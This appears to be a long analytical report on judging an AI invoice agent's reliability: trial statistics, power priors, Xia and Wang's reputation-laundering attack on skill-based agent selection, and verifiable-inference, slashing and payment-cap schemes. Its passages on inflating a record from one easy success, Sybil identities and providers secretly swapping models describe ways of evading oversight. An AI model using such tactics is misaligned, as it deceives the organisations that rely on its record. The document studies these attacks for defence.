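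This arithmetic assumes the tasks are independent. If the 59 invoices come from one supplier and share a template, the agent may get them all right for a single reason, and the trial would provide evidence closer to that from one task than from 59. A better trial would spread the invoices over many suppliers.

The trial tasks must also be typical of later work. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test have the same mix of inputs as later use, since one rare input can break a program. A three-day trial in the middle of a month might include no credit notes or new suppliers. Local evidence has an advantage here over an outside record, because the manufacturer can see its own mix of invoices and choose the trial to match. But a trial without errors in March may still be a poor predictor of how the agent will perform during the year-end rush.

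Finally, someone has to notice every failure. If the clerk catches only half of the wrong matches, an agent that fails 5% of the time appears to fail 2.5% of the time. Its chance of completing a 59-invoice trial with no detected failures rises from 5% to 22%, and the manufacturer would need 119 invoices to bring that chance back down to 5%.

### Littlewood and Strigini on very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failure could kill people. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and they asked what evidence could show that a program met it.

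They considered the best possible test result, a long run with no failures at all. An observer with no prior opinion about the program watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run cleanly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running cleanly for a billion more.

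The same reasoning applies to tasks. With the flat prior of the beta model, the chance of m further successes after n successes and no failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If the agent processes the manufacturer's first month of 600 invoices without a mistake, the chance of a second clean month is about 50%, and the chance of a clean year after the first month is about 8%. These figures are pessimistic if the manufacturer has good reason to expect a reliable agent, but then the manufacturer's confidence comes largely from that reason rather than from the month of testing.

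Littlewood and Strigini give an example of this. Someone who wants to be confident that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must already believe it is that reliable before the test begins. A program that good would be expected to run for a thousand hours without failure, but so would many far worse programs.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap. In data from one command and control system, almost quadrupling the estimated mean time between failures took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, while the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

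They were no more hopeful about a developer's past products. Five successes in five earlier products would give the sixth a 6/7 chance of success, on the generous assumption that all six are alike, and there was no accepted way to measure how alike two programs are. Combining a good history with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, though in their view not dramatically more. Their argument therefore limits what the manufacturer can learn from its own trial, but it doesn't make the outside record much better evidence.

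*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reaffirms the basic message of the pair's earlier work. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was then uncertain whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted.

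### Failures too rare for a local trial

The same problem arises for an invoice agent, even though it doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and it is the main objection to relying on local evidence. Suppose again that the agent causes one duplicate payment in every 2,000 invoices, and that each duplicate costs $20,000. The average loss is then $10 an invoice. If the agent saves $4 in clerks' time on each invoice, the manufacturer still loses $6 an invoice on average. Yet the first month will probably contain no duplicate payment, and the manufacturer will see only a saving of $2,400.

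Surgeons who report a series of operations with no deaths or complications have a similar problem, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out, at 95% confidence, only complication rates above about 3%, and a 3% rate would be terrible if the complication were a fatal injury.

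Defenders of local evidence can reply that many decisions don't depend on such rare events. If the agent only proposes matches and a clerk approves them, a mistake wastes a few minutes, and the manufacturer mainly needs to know whether the agent is right 95 times in 100 or only 80. A few days' work is usually enough to find out. The manufacturer can limit the agent to proposing matches while collecting this evidence. This is similar to the lowest of four levels in *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), where an agent drafts actions but never carries them out.

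They can also question whether the outside record is any better. A pool of 12,000 clean invoices from twenty firms is evidence about duplicate payments at those firms. If the manufacturer's duplicates would come from its own habit of renumbering orders when a delivery is late, the twenty firms would never have seen that kind of duplicate. But some rare failures come from a fault in the agent itself that would appear anywhere, and for those the pooled record is better evidence than one firm's trial.

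Another answer is to gather local evidence faster. The manufacturer probably has several years of old invoices that its clerks have matched. An agent could work through copies of three years' worth, or 21,600 invoices, in a test system without waiting for new ones to arrive. A run with no failures would put the 95% limit on the failure rate at about one in 7,200. Littlewood and Strigini discussed this sort of simulated testing in 2011 and identified its weaknesses. Some of the clerks' old matches will be wrong, and a test system may not reproduce the delay or lost connection that makes an agent send a payment twice.

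Planted cases can reveal more if the manufacturer knows which fault to look for, but they can't cover faults nobody has thought of. Suppose duplicate payments happen when a supplier resends an invoice under a new number, one invoice in 200 is a resend, and the agent pays one resend in ten. This gives the same overall rate of one in 2,000. An ordinary month contains about three resends, so the manufacturer will probably see nothing wrong. If it plants 59 resends in a test, it has a 99.8% chance of catching the fault. Littlewood and Strigini recommended looking specifically for dangerous failures, but they saw stress testing as a way to find software faults, not to measure reliability.

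For the failures that remain, they suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the manufacturer could have its accounting system refuse a second payment against the same order and delivery. That check would also need testing, but a few lines of fixed code could do it, and those are far easier to test than an agent. The agent's trial would then only have to show that the agent matches invoices well enough to be worth using.

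## The case for counting outside success at a discount

An organisation can also combine an outside record with local results. The manufacturer could start from the first firm's 980 successes in 1,000 tasks but count each as only a fraction of a local success. The outside record would then provide an estimate on the first day, before any local results exist, and results from the manufacturer's own invoices would soon outweigh it. If the first firm's record turned out to be a poor guide, those results would quickly correct the estimate.

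Statisticians use the term partial pooling for counting outside results at a discount. Complete pooling combines two sets of results as if they shared one success rate, and no pooling keeps them separate. Partial pooling assumes that the two rates differ but are related, so each set of results is some evidence about the other rate. This is often done with a hierarchical model, which treats an agent's success rate at each firm as a draw from a shared distribution. If the rates at known firms are close together, the rate at a new firm is probably similar, and the known firms' results count heavily in estimating it. If the rates vary widely, the estimate depends more on the new firm's own results.

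### The power prior

Much of the work on this problem comes from medicine, where researchers want to add data from earlier trials when a new trial recruits too few patients to settle a question. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods and warns that careless use of old data biases the result when the old and new data conflict.

One of the simplest methods is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. It takes the likelihood of the old data, meaning their probability for a given success rate p, and raises it to a power w between 0 and 1. For s successes and f failures, this turns p^s × (1 − p)^f into p^(ws) × (1 − p)^(wf), which is the same as multiplying both counts by w. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* adds the reduced counts to a flat prior, which gives the estimate from the beta reputation system with one extra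 number in it:

estimated success rate = (w × outside successes + local successes + 1) / (w × outside tasks + local tasks + 2)

Suppose the invoice agent fails 4 of its first 10 tasks at the manufacturer, and later 40 of its first 100.

| Weight w | Before any local tasks | After 4 failures in 10 | After 40 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
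| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

If outside results count at full weight, the ten local tasks barely change the estimate. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 98% would fail four or more tasks in only about one of every 33,000 sets of ten, so the manufacturer has very good reason to think that its invoices are different. Full weighting cannot account for that difference, because it assumes that the agent has the same success rate at both firms. Even after 100 local tasks, the estimate is 0.94 for an agent that gets four in ten of the manufacturer's invoices wrong.

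With a weight of zero, the estimate follows the local results closely but is very uncertain at first. After ten tasks, its central 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.83. With a weight of 0.02, the outside record counts as 20 results. It gives the manufacturer a reasonable starting estimate, and the local results outweigh it after 20 invoices, or about a day's work.

### Where a weight of 0.02 could come from

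According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the power prior has been that the weight is hard to choose. For the invoice agent, one argument for a low weight is that the first firm's 1,000 results are not independent, since they share suppliers, templates and matching rules.

If n results are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair of results instead has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The results then carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

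effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 results and a correlation ρ of 0.05, the effective size is 1,000/50.95, or about 20, so each result counts as about 0.02 of an independent one. A longer record from the same firm would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. The first 100 results alone give an effective size of about 17.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.01 would make the record worth 91 results, and 0.2 would make it worth five. One way to judge whether 0.05 is plausible is by how much success rates vary between firms. If the average is 98%, a correlation of 0.05 implies a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

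Even 20 results may be too generous. The formula measures how well the first firm's record estimates the average rate across all firms, but the manufacturer may differ from the average as well. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, worked out which weight makes the power prior give the same answer as a hierarchical model. If τ² is the variance between firms and σ² is the variance of single results within a firm, the weight is:

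w = 1 / (1 + 2nτ²/σ²)

The 2 appears because both firms can differ from the average. With a correlation of 0.05, τ²/σ² is 0.05/0.95 and the weight for 1,000 results is about 0.009, so the record counts as about nine results instead of 20. The estimate after 4 failures in 10 local tasks is then 0.76 instead of 0.83. The equivalence is exact for normally distributed measurements and approximate for large sets of successes and failures, so with only ten local tasks it is a rough guide.

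Records from more firms would help only to a limited extent, because they would establish the average success rate more precisely without showing how far the manufacturer's own rate is from it. In the same model, the combined record would never be worth more than about 19 results, however many firms contributed. The larger benefit is that several firms' records would show how much success rates vary between firms, so the manufacturer could estimate the correlation instead of guessing it.

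A single low weight also discards most of the best evidence about rare failures. At a weight of 0.02, the 12,000 clean invoices from twenty firms count as 240, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.025% to about 1.25%. That limit is much too cautious for faults in the agent itself, so the manufacturer might reasonably use a higher weight for them than for wrong matches.

### The best weight for a known difference

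Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, approaches the choice from the other direction. He assumes that the difference between the old and new success rates is known and asks which weight gives the best predictions. His measure is log-loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to what actually happened gets smaller. For successes and failures, the best weight is approximately:

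w = 1 / (2nD + 1)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For an outside rate of 0.98 and a local rate of q, it is 0.98 × ln(0.98/q) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/(1 − q)). The table applies the formula to the invoice agent. The last row is rough because the approximation is less accurate when the borrowed record is small.

| True success rate at the manufacturer | Best weight | The 1,000 results count as |
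|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 97% | 0.20 | 205 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 40 |
| 93% | 0.019 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.003 | 3 |

A difference of one percentage point removes four-fifths of the record's value. If the agent succeeds at 93% of the manufacturer's invoices, a weight of 0.02 is about right, and even a million outside results would be worth only about 19 of the manufacturer's own.

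The formula needs the local success rate as an input, which the manufacturer doesn't know. Reznik suggests estimating the difference from the spread among several earlier data sets, and argues that a rough estimate is enough because the penalty changes slowly near the best weight. Setting the weight too low is safer than setting it too high. His formula adds about 0.7 to the penalty when the weight is ten times too low and about 3.3 when it is ten times too high. In one of his examples, with 1,000 old results at a 30% success rate and 4,096 new ones at 50%, the penalty was 3.2 at the best weight and 67.4 at full weight. Ignoring the old data would have given a penalty of about 4. An organisation that is unsure of the weight should therefore choose a low one.

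He also shows that discounting a whole record works better than using a small part of it at full weight. A random sample of 20 of the first firm's results would have a 67% chance of containing no failures, whereas counting all 1,000 at a weight of 0.02 keeps the failures in proportion. If the agent and the invoices stay the same, the manufacturer doesn't need to lower the weight as its own results come in, because the outside record's share of the total shrinks anyway. Deciding which old evidence still applies after a change is a separate problem.

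### Letting local results change the weight

Some methods adjust the borrowing once local results are available. The robust mixture, which Chen and colleagues review, combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one. In a simple version, the manufacturer starts with a 50% chance that its invoices have the same success rate as the first firm's and a 50% chance that the first firm's record is irrelevant to them. Ten local tasks are enough to shift those probabilities a long way.

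| Successes in 10 local tasks | Chance that the two firms share a rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.97 |
| 9 | 65% | 0.93 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 0.58 |

This approach is attractive because the outside record counts for a lot while it agrees with local experience and for almost nothing after a clear conflict. But the even odds are a judgement, and they matter most at the start, when the manufacturer has no local results to correct them.

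Another approach gives the weight w its own prior distribution and estimates it along with the success rate. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of models, the learned weight converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not converge to one when they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) makes the same point in its title. Reznik thinks the fall to zero is correct, because the best weight for a mismatched record also shrinks as the record grows, while the number of results the record is equivalent to levels off. He considers the failure to reach one a real loss of information. That loss is minor for the manufacturer, because an agent that works as well there as at the first firm will soon have a good local record.

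None of these methods corrects an outside record that overstates an agent's success rate. A lower weight makes the estimate less certain and moves it slightly towards 0.5, but the part taken from the outside record is still centred on 98%. If a vendor has picked its best customer's results for a sales meeting, the local rate is more likely to be below 98% than above it. The manufacturer would then have good reason to lower the starting success rate as well as the weight.

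### Xia and Wang on borrowing between skills

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied discounted evidence for language-model agents directly, although they borrowed it between skills and not between organisations. They wanted to know how a system that assigns tasks should judge an agent on a kind of task that it has rarely done. Their estimate for a skill is a weighted average of the agent's scores on different skills:

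estimate = sum of (weight × number of results × average score) / sum of (weight × number of results)

Results on the skill itself have a weight of 1, those on related skills a weight of β, between 0 and 1, and those on unrelated skills a weight of 0. Suppose the invoice agent has also reviewed ten contracts, six of them correctly, and β is 0.1. Its estimate for contracts is (6 + 98)/(10 + 100), or 0.95. The invoice record is so large that even at a weight of 0.1 it counts ten times as much as the ten contracts.

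Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills, arranged in two related groups. They measured regret, the gap between the chosen agent's true ability and the best available agent's, averaged over the skills. Borrowing helped when the agents differed a lot, each had few results per skill, and the skills were related. With one result per skill and large differences between agents, regret was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 without.

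The advantage disappeared as direct results accumulated. When the agents were very similar, one overall score per agent was good enough. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made the choices slightly worse. An adaptive version avoided this by estimating the correlations between skills from the agents' results and borrowing only between positively correlated skills. A β of about 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit.

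Xia and Wang then looked at published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps and a program checks the outcome. The data covered 14 agents on 168 tasks across seven apps. Using the best overall agent for every task gave an average score of 0.743, and choosing the best agent for each app raised it to 0.784. The share of tasks completed rose from 48.8% to 54.2%. Different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music. The agents combined four kinds of scaffolding with models from before 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current agents may show a different pattern.

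This is evidence that a single score can hide useful differences, but not that borrowing works, because the comparison used each agent's own results on each app. The comparison probably also overstates the gain. Xia and Wang used the same results, about 24 per agent and app, both to choose the agents and to score them, so luck partly determined which agent came top for each app.

Their other comparisons are open to the same doubt. When they split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 results per agent and app, the gain rose to between 0.06 and 0.09. On a harder set with about 48 results each, it fell to 0.01. They attribute this to how strongly the skills were correlated, but luck would also produce larger gains from smaller samples.

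### Why one result is enough to launder a reputation

Reputation laundering means building a good record on easy tasks in order to be trusted with different ones. Borrowing between skills makes this possible, and Xia and Wang's formula makes it very cheap. Suppose an agent has B results on an easy skill, with an average score of o, and none on the target skill. The target skill contributes nothing to either sum, so the estimate is:

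(β × B × o) / (β × B) = o

Both β and B cancel out, so the agent inherits its full score from the easy skill whether the weight is 0.9 or 0.001, and whether it has done a thousand easy tasks or one. A single success gives it a perfect estimate for work it has never attempted. This happens because the weight only limits how much borrowed results count relative to direct ones, and the agent has no direct results.

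Xia and Wang tested the attack on the AppWorld data, using note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. Scores on the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so it was reasonable to use results on one to predict results on the other. They added an agent that was perfect at notes and useless at phone tasks. The system began sending it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94, whether the agent had one note-taking result or 24. The 0.94 seems to be the loss on phone tasks alone, since an average over seven apps could not get that high with an agent that is perfect at one of them.

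The attack also distorted the evidence on whether to judge agents by skill or by a single overall score. On honest data, choosing by skill improved the score in this test by 0.19. With the attacker's perfect notes record included, choosing by skill appeared to lower it by 0.06. An operator who trusted that figure would have gone back to a single score per agent, when the better response was to exclude the attacker.

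Most of the obvious defences failed. Limiting the number of easy results didn't help because an attacker needs only one, and lowering β had no effect because β cancels out. Capping the borrowed amount also failed. The adaptive version had worked well on honest data, but it failed here because notes and phone tasks were in fact correlated. A detector identified the attackers perfectly, but detection doesn't help unless the system acts on the warnings.

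### No borrowing without direct evidence

The defence that worked was a zero-evidence gate, which prevents an agent from borrowing from other skills until it has at least one result on the target skill. The gate cut the attacker's benefit from 0.94 to 0 and left the honest agents' results unchanged.

An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one target task and failing. If its record on the easy skill is perfect, its estimate is then βB/(βB + 1). With β at 0.1, Xia and Wang found that the attacker needed 64 easy results to win the phone tasks again, which gives it an estimate of 0.86. After two or more failures, it did not succeed with up to 64 easy results, the most they tried, but by the formula 128 would offset two failures just as 64 offset one. The gate therefore forces the attacker to collect more easy results, which is a small obstacle if easy tasks take almost no resources.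 Xia and Wang accordingly describe the defence as bounded and don't claim that it stops attackers who use many identities.

A lucky success is a bigger problem than a failure. An agent that completes one phone task in ten could try one task under each of several new identities and keep the first identity that succeeds. With that success and a perfect notes record, its estimate would be 1.

The gate also disadvantages honest newcomers, because it excludes their outside record when an organisation has no other evidence about them. If the manufacturer applied it to the invoice agent, it would ignore the agent's 980 successes until the agent had matched its first local invoice. The manufacturer would still need some other basis for a starting estimate.

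### From skills to organisations

Xia and Wang tested only borrowing between skills, so applying their findings to organisations is an inference. The algebra still holds, because the formula doesn't depend on whether results are grouped by skill or by firm. If the manufacturer used the formula with no local results, the invoice agent would score 0.98 at any weight above zero, and a rival with one success at one other firm would score 1.

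The evidence may be worse when organisations share it, because a firm's report about an agent may be false. In AppWorld, a program checked every result, so the attacker's record on notes tasks was genuine and only the inference from it was wrong. Xia and Wang exclude unverifiable reports and subjective ratings from their study, and note that whom to believe becomes a problem again when organisations exchange reports.

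The power prior avoids the exact cancellation because it includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, called pseudo-counts, which the weight doesn't multiply. The amount of evidence therefore affects the estimate again. At a weight of 0.02, the rival's single outside success raises its estimate from 0.5 to 1.02/2.02, or 0.505, while the invoice agent, with its 1,000 results, starts at 0.94.

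The weight still needs a justification, because a large enough record can overwhelm the pseudo-counts. With 1,000 invented successes, the rival would start at 0.955, ahead of the honest invoice agent. With 50,000, it would start at 0.999. A fixed weight per result is a poor defence against someone who can produce results easily. The effective-sample formula works better because it limits how much any one firm's record can count. With a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20 results, so no number of invented successes from one firm could raise the starting estimate above 0.955. Four failures in the first ten local tasks would then lower it to 0.84. The limit has to apply to each real firm, or an attacker could avoid it by reporting through several false ones.

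### Second-hand reports in networks of agents

Some designs for networks of agents also combine direct experience with discounted reports. In an ad-hoc network, agents join, leave and exchange messages without a central controller, so each agent has to decide which others to rely on. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAPS, a system in which every agent keeps its own beta estimate for each other agent. A language model checks incoming messages for errors and misuse of tools, and its verdicts form the first-hand evidence.

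An agent can also ask others about their experience. It first compares each report with its own current estimate, dividing the difference between the two averages by their combined standard deviation. If the result reaches a set threshold, the agent rejects the report unless the reporter has earned its trust. It multiplies the counts in accepted reports by a discount between 0 and 1 and adds them to its own counts. Li and colleagues do this so that indirect evidence "can modulate but does not overwhelm first-hand observations".

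RAPS answered 83% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly in a test with two honest agents and three adversarial ones, compared with 33% when Li and colleagues removed the reputation layer. The difference shows the value of the whole layer, including the first-hand checks, but not how much the discounted reports contributed.

Even with the discount, a reporter's results can outweigh first-hand evidence. If a reporter has 1,000 results and the discount is 0.1, its report adds 100 counts, while each first-hand check adds one. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the agent also adds the reporter's full discounted counts each time it asks, so it can count the same results repeatedly. An organisation that adopted the rule would want to limit how many counts each reporter can add in total and count each result only once.

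The comparison with current beliefs also has weaknesses. With no local results, the manufacturer's estimate is so uncertain that the first firm's record differs from it by only 1.7 standard deviations, so with a threshold of 2 the manufacturer would accept the record. After 4 failures in 10 local tasks, the difference is 2.9 and the manufacturer would reject it, which is right if the two firms' invoices differ. But if the agent's first ten local tasks all succeed, an honest report of 600 successes in 1,000 differs from the manufacturer's estimate by about 4 standard deviations, and the manufacturer would reject a warning that it ought to investigate.

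## The case for checks, limits and stakes in place of a track record

Every method so far is a way to improve the manufacturer's estimate of how often the agent will succeed. The manufacturer could instead organise the work so that it doesn't need a good estimate. If the manufacturer can check each result before acting on it, or cap its own losses, a bad agent does little damage. It can then take on an agent while knowing almost nothing about the agent's past.

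Suppose the agent only proposes matches. The accounting system accepts a match when the supplier, order number, quantities and price all agree with the order and the delivery record. It sends the rest to a clerk, who needs three minutes for each invoice. If these rules catch every wrong match, an agent that is right 98% of the time leaves the clerk 12 of the month's 600 invoices, or 36 minutes of work. An agent that is right 60% of the time leaves 240, or 12 hours. The less accurate agent creates more work but causes no wrong payments, and the manufacturer would notice the many rejected matches within a day or two. Faking a track record also becomes pointless, because the system would reject an impostor's wrong matches too.

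Few checks catch everything, however. With an imperfect check:

average loss per task = failure rate × share of failures the check misses × cost of a missed failure

If the check misses 1% of failures and each missed failure costs $1,000, an agent that always fails costs the manufacturer an average of $10 an invoice, and one that fails 2% of the time costs 20 cents. The check limits the average loss from any agent to $10 an invoice, but the loss within that limit still depends on how often the agent fails.

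### Validators who repeat the work

A customer of a remote service often can't tell whether the provider ran the model it advertised or a cheaper one. One remedy is to have other parties repeat some of the work and to penalise the provider if the results differ. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a service built by their company, Eigen Labs, that does this. The provider puts down a deposit (the stake), runs the model, and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and output with a signed receipt. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a committee of validators reruns the request, and each member votes on whether its output matches the provider's byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds find a match, the provider loses some of its deposit, a penalty known as slashing.

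Language models don't normally give identical outputs on every run, partly because rounding on graphics chips depends on the order in which numbers are added. Alves and colleagues fixed the software versions, the order of operations and the random seed. Every output then matched in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip. No outputs matched between two generations of chip, so the provider and the validators have to use the same type. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an alternative called TAO, which tolerates small rounding differences and narrows a dispute down to a single operation inside the model.

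The deposit deters cheating if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. In Alves and colleagues' model, the chance of a challenge must therefore exceed G/(G + D), where G is the gain from cheating and D is the amount the provider would lose. If a provider saves $0.05 by secretly using a cheaper model and could lose $500, challenging about one result in 10,000 is enough. If it could gain $20,000 from a falsified result, the same $500 would deter it only if validators rechecked nearly 98% of results.

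Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found a flaw in this kind of calculation when a provider works under one deposit for a long time. Suppose cheating saves a provider $50 a day, the daily chance of an audit is 1%, and a provider caught cheating loses 20% of its deposit, which starts at $25,000. The expected penalty is $50 a day, so cheating seems to gain nothing. But after the provider is caught once, its deposit falls to $20,000 and the expected penalty to $40 a day, while cheating still saves $50. If the provider has a 95% chance of staying with the service from one day to the next, the deposit has to be at least 3.8% larger to remove the incentive to cheat. If the chance is 99.9%, it has to be about three times as large.

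Shang and colleagues estimated that a provider could earn 1.5% to 8% more by cheating than by working honestly in the three systems they examined, including EigenAI. Taking the whole deposit after one offence would solve the problem, but a single mistaken audit would ruin an honest provider. They propose auditing providers more often after suspicious behaviour, raising the penalty for those with a worse history, and keeping deposits at risk for a while after a provider asks to leave. In simulations, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. They also reintroduce reputation, since the audits and penalties depend on the provider's record.

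### Attestation, cryptographic proof and the wrong invoice

Hardware attestation can show which program ran without anyone having to rerun it. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program in that area and signs it, and the customer compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. The customer has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has found a way to spy on or disturb the sealed area.

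A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the chip. The provider produces a mathematical proof, along with the output, that a particular model generated that output from a particular input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing confidential details. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Alves and colleagues, proving one pass through a full language model takes minutes to hours, and a model usually makes a pass for every word or part of a word it writes. Eigen Labs sells a competing method, but Shang and colleagues also estimate that proving a model's output takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the model.

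Re-execution, attestation and cryptographic proof help establish which program ran, but not whether it handled the invoice correctly. Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number, the supplier has two open orders for $4,200, and the agent picks the wrong one. Validators who rerun the same model on the same input will get the same wrong match and approve it. The chip will sign the expected fingerprint, and the cryptographic proof will be valid. All 20 of the agent's failures at the first firm could have passed these checks, along with its 980 successes. Alves and colleagues accordingly define correctness as agreement with what the declared model produces under the declared settings.

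These tools can still confirm that the manufacturer is getting the program that earned the 980 successes. That confirmation makes the outside record more informative, but doesn't replace it.

Other systems try to assess the output itself. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) discusses "proof of quality", in which scoring models rate each answer, and warns that providers can learn to produce nonsense that scores well. For invoices, fixed rules work better when the documents contain enough information to apply them.

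### Escrow and spending caps

In escrow, a third party holds the agent's fee until the customer accepts the work or a deadline passes. This gives the provider a reason to do the work properly, but it proves nothing about the work itself. Someone still has to decide whether the work is acceptable, and the provider has to wait for its money. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* gives seven days as the typical challenge period in systems that settle disputes by rerunning the model. Shang and colleagues' design pays providers on delivery because holding the fee until a possible audit would bring back the delay the design is meant to avoid.

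Escrow can also compensate the customer only up to the amount held. If the agent charges $1 an invoice, withholding the fee does little for a manufacturer that has paid a supplier $20,000 twice. A deposit can be larger, but the customer may not receive it. In EigenAI, the forfeited money goes to challengers and validators, and the network may destroy or keep the rest, so the deposit discourages cheating but doesn't insure the customer against it.

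A spending cap limits the loss directly, as long as the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it. If the agent can release at most $10,000 a day and someone reviews the payments every five working days, the manufacturer can lose at most $50,000 between reviews. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), by the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, calls for similar limits on purchases. Banks and merchants could verify that a person had authorised an agent and within what financial limits, and the person could withdraw that authority at any time. Verifying the agent's permission to pay would not show whether the money was owed.

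Caps on individual agents don't work well in an open market, where one fraudster can register many agents. If a buyer is willing to risk $100 on each unfamiliar provider, a fraudster with 50 false identities can take $5,000.

### How AgentValve limits false identities

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment protocol with a cap that all of a fraudster's identities have to share. It is designed for markets in which agents hire one another and anyone can register. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, called capacity, to others. A payment goes through only if the chains of trust from the buyer to the provider have enough unused capacity to cover it.

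Suppose honest participants have extended two links, worth $10 each, to members of a group of fraudsters. Every chain from an honest buyer to a fraudster must cross one of those links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any moment. The fraudsters can create 10,000 identities and extend $1,000 of capacity to one another without raising that limit.

When a payment goes through, AgentValve reserves the capacity it used so that no other payment can rely on it. If the buyer then gives positive feedback, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct link to the provider grows by the amount of the payment. Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved capacity. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, the capacity becomes available again but the link does not grow. A new provider can get its first capacity by paying a non-refundable fee of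 the same amount, so new identities don't come with free capacity.

Malicious buyers could abuse this by buying from honest providers and then complaining about them, which would destroy capacity that honest participants need. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of links in a chain and prove that attackers can destroy capacity worth at most (H − 1) times what they have paid honest participants, where H is the maximum number of links. With a limit of six, attackers who had paid $100 could destroy at most $500 of capacity.

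These guarantees assume that the blockchain is secure and that a set of initial participants, called TrustRoots, are honest. The TrustRoots have much the same role as the pre-trusted participants in EigenTrust, so someone still has to choose them well.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a trust network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, which they built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They attached up to 10,000 false identities to selected groups and compared AgentValve with two other policies, one that based payment limits on total positive feedback and one that based them on total reported sales. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under both of these policies, up to 10,000 times the starting amount, but didn't grow under AgentValve. This result mainly confirms that the software follows the mathematics, since the false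 identities were all behind the links that set the limit.

A common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 to process. A bigger drawback is that the protocol refused half of 100 sampled requests on the Ethereum network, even under the loosest settings tested. For 44 of those 50, the network didn't have enough capacity under any settings. The protocol allowed all 100 requests on a simulated network with 8,192 participants and many more links per participant, so it may suit a mature market better than the current one.

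The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cap losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the fraudsters can take another $20. They can also make honest sales first to gain capacity, much as the men with the fake painting built up their ratings. Because the provider is paid at the start, negative feedback doesn't return the buyer's money. AgentValve would limit the fees the manufacturer risks on an unknown agent, but not what the agent could do inside the manufacturer's accounting system.

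### A research programme on proving facts about the world

The wrong match to a $4,200 order would pass every check on the program because the error concerns what the manufacturer ordered and received, which is outside the program. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) plans to study how agents could prove claims about such facts. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, announced the centre on 7 October as a collaboration between the University of Cambridge and three other organisations. It has £2.4 million from ARIA, a British research funding agency, whose *Funded projects* page lists it under a programme of nearly £50 million on secure coordination between agents.

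Kleppmann gives the example of a company that wants to prove that its steel is low-carbon without revealing its accounts. It could prove that a list of transactions came from its bank, link each payment to an invoice, and show that it bought green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke. It would also have to prove that it wasn't reselling another producer's steel. A zero-knowledge proof would combine this evidence without disclosing the transactions.

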